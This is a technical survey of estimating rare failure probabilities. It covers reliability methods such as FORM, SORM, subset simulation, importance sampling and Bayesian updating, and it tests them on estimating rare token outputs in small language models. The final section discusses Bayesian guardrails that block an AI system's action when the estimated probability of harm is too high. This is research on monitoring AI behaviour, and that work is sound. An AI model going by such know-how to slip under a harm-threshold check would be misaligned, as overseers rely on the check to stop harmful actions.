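| Numerical integration | $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |

FORM underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 23. At the design point the ten other inputs are all zero, but when failure occurs their squares add up to about 17 on average, which lowers the threshold for $u_1$ from 5 to about 4.1. SORM accounts for this, and its estimate is only 37% too high. The saddlepoint formula is more accurate than both, but it applies only because the failure condition here is a sum of independent variables with known generating functions.

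Sign conventions differ between papers, and confusing them would cause a large error. Wrongly using $+0.1$ for each curvature gives a factor of 0.13 and a probability of $3.8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 177 times too low. Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, write the factor with a minus sign because they describe failure by a function that increases toward it.

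### Accuracy in the limit and in high dimensions

SORM is asymptotically exact, meaning that the ratio of its estimate to the true probability goes to 1 as the failure region moves away from the origin without changing shape. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for this: the limit-state function must be smooth, the failure point nearest the origin (the design point) must be unique, the gradient there must be nonzero, and every $1+\beta\kappa_i$ must be positive. Failures then concentrate around the design point, so the shape of the boundary elsewhere stops mattering.

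*Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler, 2020) shows that FORM is not asymptotically exact in general. Doubling the size of the failure region in the example moves the boundary from 5 to 10 and halves the coefficient to 0.025. The curvature also halves, so $\beta\kappa_i$ stays at $-0.5$ and the SORM factor stays at 32. SORM's error falls from 37% to 10%, but FORM's estimate goes from 23 to 29 times too low. The true probability is then $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the limit may not be a good guide for probabilities around one in a million.

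At a fixed $\beta$, SORM can become inaccurate as the number of inputs grows. Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, prove that with $d$ directions along the boundary, SORM's relative error is generically of order $d^2/\beta^2$. They also construct a case where the error is that large, so a better proof can't remove the requirement that $d^2$ be small relative to $\beta^2$ in general. For the family of examples used here, direct calculation gives $(d^2-2d)/(8\beta^2)$ as the leading term of the error. The table keeps the coefficient at 0.05 and changes only the number of squared inputs.

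| Squared inputs | FORM | SORM | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 10 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 30 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0094 | 0.00064 |
| 100 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 320 million | 0.50 |

With 100 squared inputs, the structure fails half the time, but FORM's estimate of the failure probability is less than one in three million. SORM's estimate is also wrong, but it is absurd enough that an engineer would notice. With 30 squared inputs, SORM's estimate of 0.0094 is 15 times too high, and an engineer would have no reason to doubt it from the value alone.

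SORM can also miss an effect of dimension completely. Katsevich and Katsevich give an example whose boundary is flat to second order at the design point and curves only through fourth-order terms. The curvature factor is 1, so FORM and SORM give the same estimate. Both overestimate the probability by a fraction of roughly $(d^2+2d)/(24\beta^2)$ when that quantity is small. For $d = 10$ directions and $\beta = 5$, this is 20%. Agreement between FORM and SORM is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

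According to Schorlepp and Grafke, many reliability engineers consider SORM hopeless for high-dimensional nonlinear problems, because of its inaccuracy and the amount of computation needed to find so many curvatures. They disagree, citing examples of systems driven by random noise at every time step, which can have thousands of inputs. Whether SORM works for such systems depends on how many directions have appreciable curvature. Adding a million inputs that had no effect on $g$ would leave the table above unchanged, since each would have zero curvature and contribute a factor of 1.

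Tong and colleagues use this to reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of extreme tsunamis. Their model has 20 random slips between tectonic plates, and they compute only the largest curvatures, using an iterative method that doesn't build the full matrix of second derivatives. Few curvatures were large, and their number didn't grow as the event became more extreme. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) extends the approach to systems with random forcing in continuous time, including a three-dimensional fluid flow.

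That extension assumes that the strength of the noise doesn't depend on the system's state. Schorlepp and Grafke show that when it does, applying the ordinary formula to ever finer time steps becomes impractical, and the correction needs a different kind of determinant plus an extra term. Even with the right formula, they recommend SORM as the first step of an analysis when the failure region is complicated, rather than as a replacement for sampling.

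### Several failure points, or the wrong one

A single design point accounts for only one way of failing. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) uses an example with two inputs in which failure means

$$u_2 > 5 - 0.5\,(u_1 - 0.1)^2 .$$

The boundary is a parabola that comes close to the origin on both sides, with design points at distances of 2.91 and 3.09. Using only the nearer point gives a probability of 0.0018. Combining the two gives 0.0028, compared with 0.0030 from 100 million Monte Carlo samples.

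Missing one of two similar design points makes the estimate about half the true probability, which may be tolerable, but there can be many more points. If a system fails when any of 1,000 independent standard normal inputs exceeds 5, there are 1,000 design points equally near the origin. FORM at one of them gives $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, and the true probability is about 1,000 times higher.

The search can also stop at the wrong point. A common algorithm, the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler iteration, replaces the boundary with its linear approximation at the current point $u_k$ and jumps to the nearest point on it:

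$$u_{k+1} = \frac{\nabla g(u_k)\cdot u_k - g(u_k)}{\|\nabla g(u_k)\|^2}\, \nabla g(u_k).$$

Suppose the engineer centres the parabola by changing 0.1 to 0, and starts the search at the origin. The first step lands on the parabola's peak at $(0, 5)$, and the search stays there. The engineer would report $\beta = 5$ and a probability of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The real design points are at $(\pm 2.83, 1)$, with $\beta = 3$, and the true probability is 0.0029, ten thousand times higher.

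Computing the curvature would expose this mistake. The parabola has $\kappa = -1$ at its peak, so $1+\beta\kappa = -4$ and Breitung's factor doesn't exist. A negative value means that the boundary gets closer to the origin as it leaves the point, so the point isn't a local minimum of the distance. But the check can't detect a local minimum that isn't the nearest one. With the original parabola, a search that starts at $(1, 0)$ converges to the farther design point, passes the check, and gives a third of the true probability.

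Starting the search from many places helps, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that one design point dominates is hard in high dimensions. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), the search may fail when $g$ has a complicated landscape, because it relies on $g$ decreasing toward the most central failure point. Subset simulation is a common check on FORM, but it relies on a similar assumption. Breitung (2017) calls for ways to test such assumptions in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*.

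### Unobserved tails and uncertain parameters

Step 2 uses the inputs' distributions far beyond the range of any data. For example, a structure might fail when its load exceeds 15, where the load has mean 10 and standard deviation 1. With only one input, the failure boundary is a single point, so FORM adds no error. The estimated failure probability then depends entirely on which distribution the engineer chooses for the load.

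| Distribution of the load | 99% quantile | Reliability index | P(load above 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.3 | 5.0 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Lognormal | 12.5 | 4.1 | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Gumbel | 13.1 | 3.1 | $9.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

A sample of 100 loads would have about one value beyond the 99% quantile, so it would do little to distinguish these distributions. The choice between them changes the failure probability by a factor of 3,200, far more than the curvature correction does in the worked example.

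Even when the type of distribution is right, its parameters are uncertain, and different parameter values give different indices. If the posterior for the index is approximately normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, we can average the failure probability over it as in the earlier normal model with an unknown mean, which gives an overall index of $m/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With $m = 5$ and $s = 0.5$, this index is 4.47, which makes failure 14 times more likely than at an index of 5. If $s$ is always 20% of $m$, the overall index can't exceed 5 however strong the structure is, because strengthening the structure also makes its index more uncertain.

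An engineer can also include the parameters among the inputs and run FORM on everything together. In the running example, one standard normal input determines the rate through its Gamma posterior, and another determines the load given the rate. Direct calculation gives these results for the next load:

| Method | Load above 20 | Load above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 1 plugged in | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ |
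| FORM with the rate as an input | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Exact | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |

FORM estimates the probability of a load above 20 to within 6%, and of a load above 100 to within 12%. Its design points are at rates of 0.34 and 0.094, so the optimiser moves directly to the low rates that cause large loads. A Markov chain would reach those rates only by chance.

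This accuracy depends on transforming the rate with the exact posterior. If the engineer uses the variational fit in step 2, FORM gives $1.1 \times 10^{-14}$ for a load above 100, about 3,500 times too low, because it reproduces the fit's error in the lower tail. The requirement is a bigger problem for an event about the rate alone, where FORM is exact only because the transformation already uses the tail probability that the engineer wants to know.

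Katsevich and Katsevich avoid the transformation by expanding the original density at the most likely failure point. Their formula needs the derivatives of the log density and of the boundary at that point, which can be computed even when the posterior has no usable distribution function. It also needs the posterior's normalising constant, which they approximate with an ordinary Laplace expansion at the mode. In one dimension, their formula is the expansion at the threshold, which estimated the probability of a rate above 3 as $7.3 \times 10^{-6}$, within 3% of the true value.

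A posterior with several peaks needs one more step. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), which applies the same formulas to power grids, handles a mixture of normal distributions by calculating the failure probability for each component and adding the results, weighted by the mixture's weights. For the earlier posterior with 0.1% of its mass in a second peak at 10, this gives the exact probability of a value above 8, provided the engineer knows that the second peak exists.

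### Target indices and notional probabilities

The committees that write design codes use reliability indices to choose safety factors. Most engineers then apply those factors, and the codes rarely require them to compute a failure probability for an individual building. The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, recommends the following minimum indices against collapse and similar failures. The probabilities in brackets are $\Phi(-\beta)$.

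| Consequences of failure | One year | 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as farm buildings | 4.2 ($1.3 \times 10^{-5}$) | 3.3 ($4.8 \times 10^{-4}$) |
| Medium, such as homes and offices | 4.7 ($1.3 \times 10^{-6}$) | 3.8 ($7.2 \times 10^{-5}$) |
| High, such as grandstands | 5.2 ($1.0 \times 10^{-7}$) | 4.3 ($8.5 \times 10^{-6}$) |

For homes and offices, 50 independent years at the one-year target would give a failure probability of $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is close to the 50-year target. The years would not be independent if the building had an unknown weakness that lasted its whole life, just as repeated loads were not independent when they shared an unknown rate.

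EN 1990 cautions that the reliability index does not necessarily indicate how often structures fail, because the real frequency depends heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out. Engineers call the corresponding failure probabilities notional and use them to make design rules consistent, for instance so that steel and concrete beams in similar buildings have similar indices.

A notional probability can be useful for comparing designs even if it is far from the real failure rate. If engineers use the same conventional distributions and calculation method for two designs, many of the errors affect both, and the comparison may still be sound. The comparison fails when the conventions differ. With a slightly higher capacity, a structure under the load in the earlier table would meet the one-year target for grandstands if the engineer assumed a normal distribution for the load,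 but would miss even the target for farm buildings by a wide margin with a Gumbel distribution.

It is harder to treat a computed failure probability as notional when the law states the limit as a probability. *Lecture Notes CIE4130* describes Dutch standards for primary flood defences, which set a tolerable failure probability for each dike segment. An engineer who meets such a standard with a computed reliability index has shown that the dike complies under the agreed assumptions. To show that the dike will fail no more often than the limit allows, the engineer would also need evidence for those assumptions, including the tails of the input distributions.

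Broccardo and Royset add that two structures with the same failure probability can fail with very different severity. They propose a second index based on the buffered probability of failure. To calculate it, the engineer raises the failure threshold on $g$ until the average of $g$ below the new threshold is zero, then takes the probability that $g$ falls below that threshold. For a flat boundary at $\beta = 5$, the buffered probability is $7.7 \times 10^{-7}$, about 2.7 times the ordinary one. A heavier tail beyond the boundary makes the buffered probability larger, even when the ordinary failure probability is unchanged.

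## Steering a sampler toward the rare event

When no analytic formula is reliable enough, an engineer can return to simulation and guide the draws toward the event. Splitting, which structural engineers call subset simulation, works in stages, each of which keeps the draws closest to the event and uses them to generate closer ones. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution under which the event is common, then corrects the result with weights. Either method can replace billions of draws with thousands, but either can miss the main way the event happens. Errors in the starting distribution also carry over to the estimate, and these were the main source of error when researchers tried splitting on language models.

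### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Give every draw a score $s$ that rises as the draw gets closer to the event, so that the event is a score above some threshold $u$. With intermediate thresholds $u_1 < u_2 < \dots < u_T = u$, and $u_0 = -\infty$, the probability is a product:

$$P(s > u) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s > u_t \mid s > u_{t-1}).$$

Six factors of 0.1 make one in a million, and a factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate by counting. The difficulty is in getting draws that satisfy each condition. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, describe the usual algorithm:

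1. Take $N$ draws from the starting distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set the next threshold so that a tenth of the draws exceed it. If that threshold is beyond $u$, use $u$ and go to step 5.
3. Discard the draws below the threshold, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ draws again.
4. Move each copy with a few MCMC steps, rejecting any move that takes the score below the threshold. Return to step 2.
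5. Multiply 0.1 for each intermediate threshold by the fraction of the current draws that exceed $u$.

The survivors already follow the right distribution for the next level, so the chains in step 4 don't need time to converge and only have to move far enough that the copies stop resembling each other.

If they do, the squared relative error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-p_t}{p_t},$$

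where $p_t$ is the factor at level $t$. For a probability of $10^{-6}$ and a relative error of 10%, Bect and colleagues calculate that splitting needs 5,400 draws per level and 29,700 evaluations of the score in total. Plain counting needs 100 million. The same calculation for $10^{-9}$ gives about 66,000 evaluations, so making the event a thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the work.

In the running example, the thresholds for a rate above 3 would be close to 1.42, 1.88, 2.27, 2.62 and 2.95, and 71% of the draws above 2.95 would exceed 3. For a load above 100, each draw pairs a rate with a load, and the score is the load. The thresholds run from 2.6 to 90. Higher thresholds select lower rates, because a rate whose load exceeds $x$ has a Gamma(10, $10+x$) distribution. At the last threshold the average rate is 0.1, and ordinary posterior draws almost never fall that low. The table assumes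 nearly independent draws within each level and one evaluation per move.

| | Rate above 3 | Next load above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Number of factors | 6 | 11 |
| Draws per level for 10% error | 4,500 | 9,200 |
| Total evaluations | 25,000 | 92,000 |
| Draws needed by plain counting | 14 million | 2.6 trillion |

The best use of ordinary MCMC output was to average the exact conditional probabilities over posterior draws, and this method needed 4.0 billion draws to estimate the probability of a load above 100.

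*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) shows that all values between 0.1 and 0.3 for each factor are about equally efficient, so the choice of 0.1 isn't critical. By its formula, factors of 0.01 would need about three times as many evaluations as factors of 0.2.

### Slow chains, poor scores and missed regions

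Draws within a level are usually dependent, so the real error is larger than the formula gives. If each level's effective sample size is a fifth of $N$, the engineer needs five times as many draws, or about 460,000 in total for a load above 100. That is still a tiny fraction of the draws needed for counting.

In models with many inputs, a badly chosen chain may hardly move. Zuev and colleagues note that simulations of structures under random shaking often have about 1,000 inputs, because the force at every time step is random. Suppose each input is standard normal and an ordinary Metropolis sampler proposes a change of about 1 in all of them at once. The proposal lowers the log density by about 500 on average, so the sampler almost never accepts it. The sampler would accept very small steps, but they would leave the copies almost where they started. The standard remedy is to accept or reject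 the change to each input separately, then run the structural model once to check whether the combined result is still above the threshold.

A poor score is more dangerous. If the score stays constant until the event happens, splitting has no intermediate levels to climb and does no better than counting. If the score tracks only one of several ways to fail, the sampler can climb toward the wrong one.

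Suppose a structure has two components, with independent standard normal stresses $u_1$ and $u_2$. The first component fails when $u_1$ exceeds 6, and it bends visibly as it approaches that point. The second snaps without warning when $u_2$ exceeds 4.5. The structure's failure probability is $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly all of it from the second component. An engineer who scores draws by how much the structure bends will steer the sampler toward larger $u_1$ but not larger $u_2$. A run of 66,000 evaluations has about an 80% chance of never producing a $u_2$ above 4.5. If that happens, the estimated failure probability will be about $10^{-9}$, 3,400 times too low.

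Repeating the run may not reveal its error, because most of the repeats would also miss the second component and would agree closely with each other. Zuev and colleagues propose a version of subset simulation that reports a full probability distribution for the failure probability instead of a single estimate. This is useful for later risk calculations, but it can't account for a failure region that no draw reached. A better score would help. If the engineer scores each draw by the larger of $u_1 - 6$ and $u_2 - 4.5$, the levels lead to both failures, but choosing this score requires knowing that the second component can snap.

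### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs only one stage. To estimate the probability of an event $A$ under a density $p$, the analyst draws from another density $q$ and averages the weighted indicator:

$$P(A) = E_q\left[\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\, \mathbf 1\{\theta \in A\}\right].$$

For a future event, the event's probability given $\theta$ takes the place of the indicator. In the running example, suppose the engineer draws rates from Gamma(10, $b$) to estimate the probability of a load above 100. The squared relative error with $N$ draws is

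$$\frac1N\left[\left(\frac{110^2}{b\,(220-b)}\right)^{10} - 1\right].$$

Setting $b = 10$ means drawing from the posterior itself, which takes 4.0 billion draws for 10% precision. With $b = 60$, which gives an average rate of 1/6, it takes about 900. With $b = 110$, every weighted value equals the exact answer, so one draw is enough. But from $b = 220$ upward the variance is infinite, because the draws concentrate on rates that are too low and the somewhat higher rates get enormous weights.

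Importance sampling with a good $q$ therefore takes less computation than splitting, and the design point from a first-order reliability analysis is a sensible place to centre $q$. However, the engineer has to find $q$ beforehand, while splitting moves samples toward the event without one. The weights also use the posterior's normalising constant, which usually has to be estimated separately.

### Treating the data as a rare event

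Using splitting to estimate a posterior tail probability requires starting from posterior draws, which may be hard to get. In 2015, Straub and Papaioannou proposed a method that also uses splitting to get these draws, called Bayesian updating with structural reliability methods (BUS). It adds an artificial variable to the model so that conditioning on data becomes conditioning on an event. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (Schneider, 2026) gives the construction and a short proof.

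Let $L(\theta)$ be the likelihood, and choose a constant $c$ small enough that $c\,L(\theta) \le 1$ everywhere. Draw $\theta$ from the prior and, independently, draw $\pi$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The BUS event is

$$\pi \le c\,L(\theta).$$

For a given $\theta$, this happens with probability $c\,L(\theta)$. The draws of $\theta$ for which it happens therefore have a density proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so they follow the posterior. The event's overall probability is $c$ times the posterior's normalising constant, so the run also estimates that constant.

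BUS needs a prior that the engineer can draw from, but the running example's prior, $1/\lambda$, has an infinite integral and can't be sampled. Suppose the first load was exactly 1. Conditioning on it gives a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which can serve as the prior for the other nine loads. Their likelihood is $\lambda^9 e^{-9\lambda}$, which has a maximum of $e^{-9}$ at a rate of 1, so the largest valid $c$ is $e^9$. The BUS event then has probability 0.29, and the engineer could simply keep the draws that satisfy it.

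The event quickly becomes rare as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the model has six independent normal parameters, the data reduce each standard deviation to a tenth of its prior value, and the prior is centred on the best estimates. The BUS event then has probability $10^{-6}$, or less if the prior is centred elsewhere. Subset simulation can reach it by using $c\,L(\theta) - \pi$ as the score.

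The constant $c$ should be just small enough that $c\,L(\theta)$ never exceeds 1. A smaller $c$ still gives the correct result but makes the event rarer than it needs to be. A larger $c$ makes the posterior too flat, because the acceptance probability can't rise above 1 near the peak of the likelihood. In the running example, a $c$ ten times too large makes the probability of a rate above 3 about five times too high. An engineer who doesn't know the maximum of the likelihood could easily make this mistake.

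A second run starts from the posterior draws and proceeds level by level toward failure, rejecting any move that violates $\pi \le c\,L(\theta)$. The product of its factors estimates the probability of failure given the data. The method does not fit a normal distribution or any other family to the posterior, so it avoids the errors in tail shape that variational and Laplace approximations introduce.

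Schneider extends BUS to data that arrive over time, such as vibration measurements from a structure with sensors. Normally, sampling would restart from the prior with each new batch of data. Schneider chooses the constants so that each new BUS event lies inside the previous one, which lets sampling continue from the existing draws. This works if the ratio of the new constant to the old one, multiplied by the likelihood of the new data given the earlier data, never exceeds 1.

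Schneider demonstrates the method on simulated vibration data from a steel frame with fatigue cracks in its welds. Different crack patterns can produce similar vibrations, so the data are consistent with several patterns. This makes splitting difficult. If the most dangerous pattern has a posterior probability of 0.1%, about five of 5,000 posterior draws will represent it, and the chains may not be able to move between patterns. Having so few draws would by itself give the estimated failure probability a relative error of about 45%, no matter how many levels follow.

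### Tests on language models

These methods are hard to check on a real structure because nobody knows its true failure probability. Researchers can run a small language model billions of times, however, and compare an estimate with a nearly exact answer. Wu and Hilton tested estimates of how often a random input makes a given token the model's top prediction. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code. For each model and input type, they usually picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

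"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each input position separately and samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's logit. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) runs a Markov chain over whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together.

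Wu and Hilton's main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), builds artificial activations instead of searching for inputs. Activations are the internal numbers from which the model computes its output. QLD records them for 65,536 random inputs, splits each set into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial sets that would make the target token the top choice. It is right only if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton ensure only that they are uncorrelated. With many more samples, QLD's accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption was causing a lasting error.

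Importance sampling performed best. On the four-layer model, the average Itakura–Saito loss was 1.48 for MHIS, 1.92 for ITGIS, 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess. A method that overestimated every token's probability tenfold would score 1.40.

Importance sampling has a serious problem that isn't visible in these scores. When none of the sampled inputs produces the token, the estimate is exactly zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every method's estimates $x$ to $ax^c + b$ before scoring them, and chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss on other tokens with known probabilities. The constant $b$ replaces each zero with a plausible small number. The scores therefore measure how informative the estimates are after a correction that an analyst with a real rare event couldn't make, because they would have no known probabilities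 to fit it to.

### Scoring estimates of small probabilities

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score the raw estimates, including zeros. Squared error is finite at zero, but it ignores relative error, so an average over many tokens depends almost entirely on the most common ones. If a method always returns zero, a token of probability $10^{-5}$ contributes 100 million times as much to the average as one of probability $10^{-9}$.

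Their shifted-power Bregman loss for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

$$p^{\alpha-2} \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt .$$

The integral adds up the distance between $t$ and the true value as $t$ moves from the true value to the estimate, with more weight on small $t$. The factor in front gives the same relative error about the same loss at every $p$. A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss is half the squared error times the factor in front when $\alpha = 0$, and exactly the Itakura–Saito loss when $\alpha = 2$. The table shows how $\alpha$ changes the balance, again with $\varepsilon = 0$.

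| Estimate | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, overestimates and underestimates incur the same penalty. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, but these settings reward useless answers. At $\alpha = 3$, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, so a method that declares every event certain scores better than one whose estimates are always too low by slightly more than a factor of two.

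They also require the loss to be proper, which means a method minimises its expected loss by reporting its best estimate. They reject squared error on the log scale because it isn't proper. Suppose an analyst thinks a probability is equally likely to be $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-8}$. The chance of the event is the average, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but reporting $10^{-6}$, which is 50 times too low, minimises the expected squared log error.

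Their own loss has the same defect at $\alpha = 1.5$ when the analyst is uncertain about $p$. The factor $p^{\alpha-2}$ then gives more weight to the possibility that $p$ is small, and the best report in this example is again $10^{-6}$. Their argument that the factor can't distort reports because it doesn't depend on the estimate holds if the analyst knows $p$. At $\alpha = 2$, the Itakura–Saito setting, the factor equals 1 and the best report is $5 \times 10^{-5}$. This setting is therefore safer for judging a probability of harm that averages over uncertain parameters, although an estimate of zero still needs a positive $\varepsilon$.

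The size of $\varepsilon$ then determines the loss for an estimate of zero. At $\alpha = 2$, Parulekar and Liu use $\varepsilon = 3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, which makes that loss about 3,000 if the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and 30 million if it is $10^{-5}$. A few zeros can therefore account for most of a method's average loss. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between the two best methods hardly changed.

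### Splitting inside a language model

Parulekar and Liu also apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing one token can change the output abruptly, so they split on the activations, which vary continuously. The score is the target token's logit (the model's raw output value for it) minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event occurs when the score is above zero.

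The MCMC steps need a density for the activations, but the true one is unknown. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations to be uncorrelated with variance near 1, then treat all 512 as independent Student t variables with 5 degrees of freedom. They call this fitted distribution a prior. Each run uses 2,000 draws, keeps the top 40% at each level, and moves each copy 900 times with steps that follow the gradient of the fitted density. Reaching a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels.

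The table shows average losses without any correction that uses the true probabilities. Lower is better.

| Method | $\alpha=1.5$, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha=2$, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,000 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

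Importance sampling now performs far worse than QLD, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking, probably mainly because the zeros now count in full. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a numerical bug that had made QLD less accurate.

Splitting does clearly better than QLD in two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but worse in all three when underestimates are penalized more. QLD's estimates are mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and at $\alpha = 2$ the penalty for a large overestimate is small. Splitting's estimates are generally closer to the truth but sometimes far too low. Underestimating a single token by a factor of a million can add about 500 to the average penalty over 2,000 tokens.

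QLD isn't a safe upper bound, even though it tends to overestimate. Its average loss at $\alpha = 2$ for hexadecimal inputs in the two-layer model is 14,600. An overestimate in this range of probabilities can produce a loss of at most about 20, so at least one token's estimate must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a loss of 17 is equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token, and a loss of 47 to being wrong by a factor of about 650. These averages exaggerate the typical error because a few bad tokens contribute so much, but an analyst couldn't tell which tokens those were.

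The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain because they are estimated from few occurrences. At $10^{-9}$ the relative standard error is 48%. This is small compared with the estimators' errors, but it can affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$, and its remaining advantage was on the rarer tokens.

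### Precise estimates under the wrong distribution

Sampling noise explains almost none of splitting's error. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 tokens. In every setting, the median standard deviation across runs was at most 0.10 in log10 units, or about 25%. The errors varied far more between tokens, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 3.1, or factors from 5 to more than 1,000. The chains also seemed to mix well, with correlations that died out within tens of steps.

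The remaining source of error is the fitted density. Splitting estimates the probability of the event under the distribution it samples from, which here is the product of t-distributions rather than the distribution of the model's real activations. To see how much this matters, Parulekar and Liu varied the degrees of freedom for 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the hardest case. The table shows the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low.

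| Fitted distribution | Share at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice made little difference with Python or English inputs, so an analyst who tested only those would have had no reason to distrust the normal distribution.

Replacing the independent t-distributions with a joint one, in which a shared scale can make all the activations extreme together, reduced the share of bad estimates from 8% to zero. With 12 tokens, that is a change from one bad estimate to none, which is weak evidence that tail dependence was the cause. The sampler may also reach activations that no input text can produce, and no fitted density solves that problem.

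Splitting from a variational fit has the same problem. In the running example, a perfect splitting run from the variational fit would estimate the probability of a load above 100 as $9.2 \times 10^{-15}$, with a small standard error, when the true probability is $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$. BUS avoids this because every move uses the actual prior and likelihood. There is no equivalent for language model activations, because nobody can write down their density.

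Splitting is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. All of these tests used a single output token, random inputs with independent tokens, and models of at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu say that performance at modern scale is untested. They mention a different approach by Angell and colleagues (2026) that handles complete responses. It fixes the question, alters the model's activations so that harmful answers become common, and uses importance weights to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. This estimate is narrower because it covers the randomness in the model's answers but not the variety of questions people ask.

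## Deciding whether the probability of harm is below a threshold

Suppose an AI system may act only if the probability of harm is below one in a million, and its model of the world contains two theories. The benign theory has a posterior probability of 0.99999 and gives the proposed action a $10^{-8}$ chance of causing harm. The dangerous theory has a posterior probability of 0.00001 and gives a chance of 0.5. The posterior predictive probability of harm is

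$$0.99999 \times 10^{-8} + 0.00001 \times 0.5 \approx 5.0 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is five times the limit, so the system should not act. An approximation that drops the dangerous theory gives $10^{-8}$, a hundredth of the limit, and the system goes ahead.

This mistake is easy to make because dropping the dangerous theory barely changes the reverse KL divergence, and 10,000 independent posterior draws fail to include it 90% of the time. If exactly one draw includes it, the estimated probability of harm is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times too high. Estimating the probability to within about 10% takes ten million draws.

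### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Instead of using the average, we can base the decision on a plausible theory that predicts a lot of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply this idea to guardrails, which are checks that block an action when its estimated harm is too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest of their harm estimates therefore can't be too low, though the average may be. They then use posterior probabilities to keep a member with a far-fetched theory from vetoing every action.

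Their bound for independent data uses the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises the posterior probability times the probability of harm. With enough data $D$, the probability of harm under the true theory $\tau^*$ satisfies

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, D) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \tilde\tau, D).$$

The proof relies on the true theory eventually having a higher posterior probability than any other. If $\tilde\tau$ is a different theory, it then has a lower posterior probability than the true theory, but its product of posterior probability and probability of harm is at least as large. It must therefore give a higher probability of harm.

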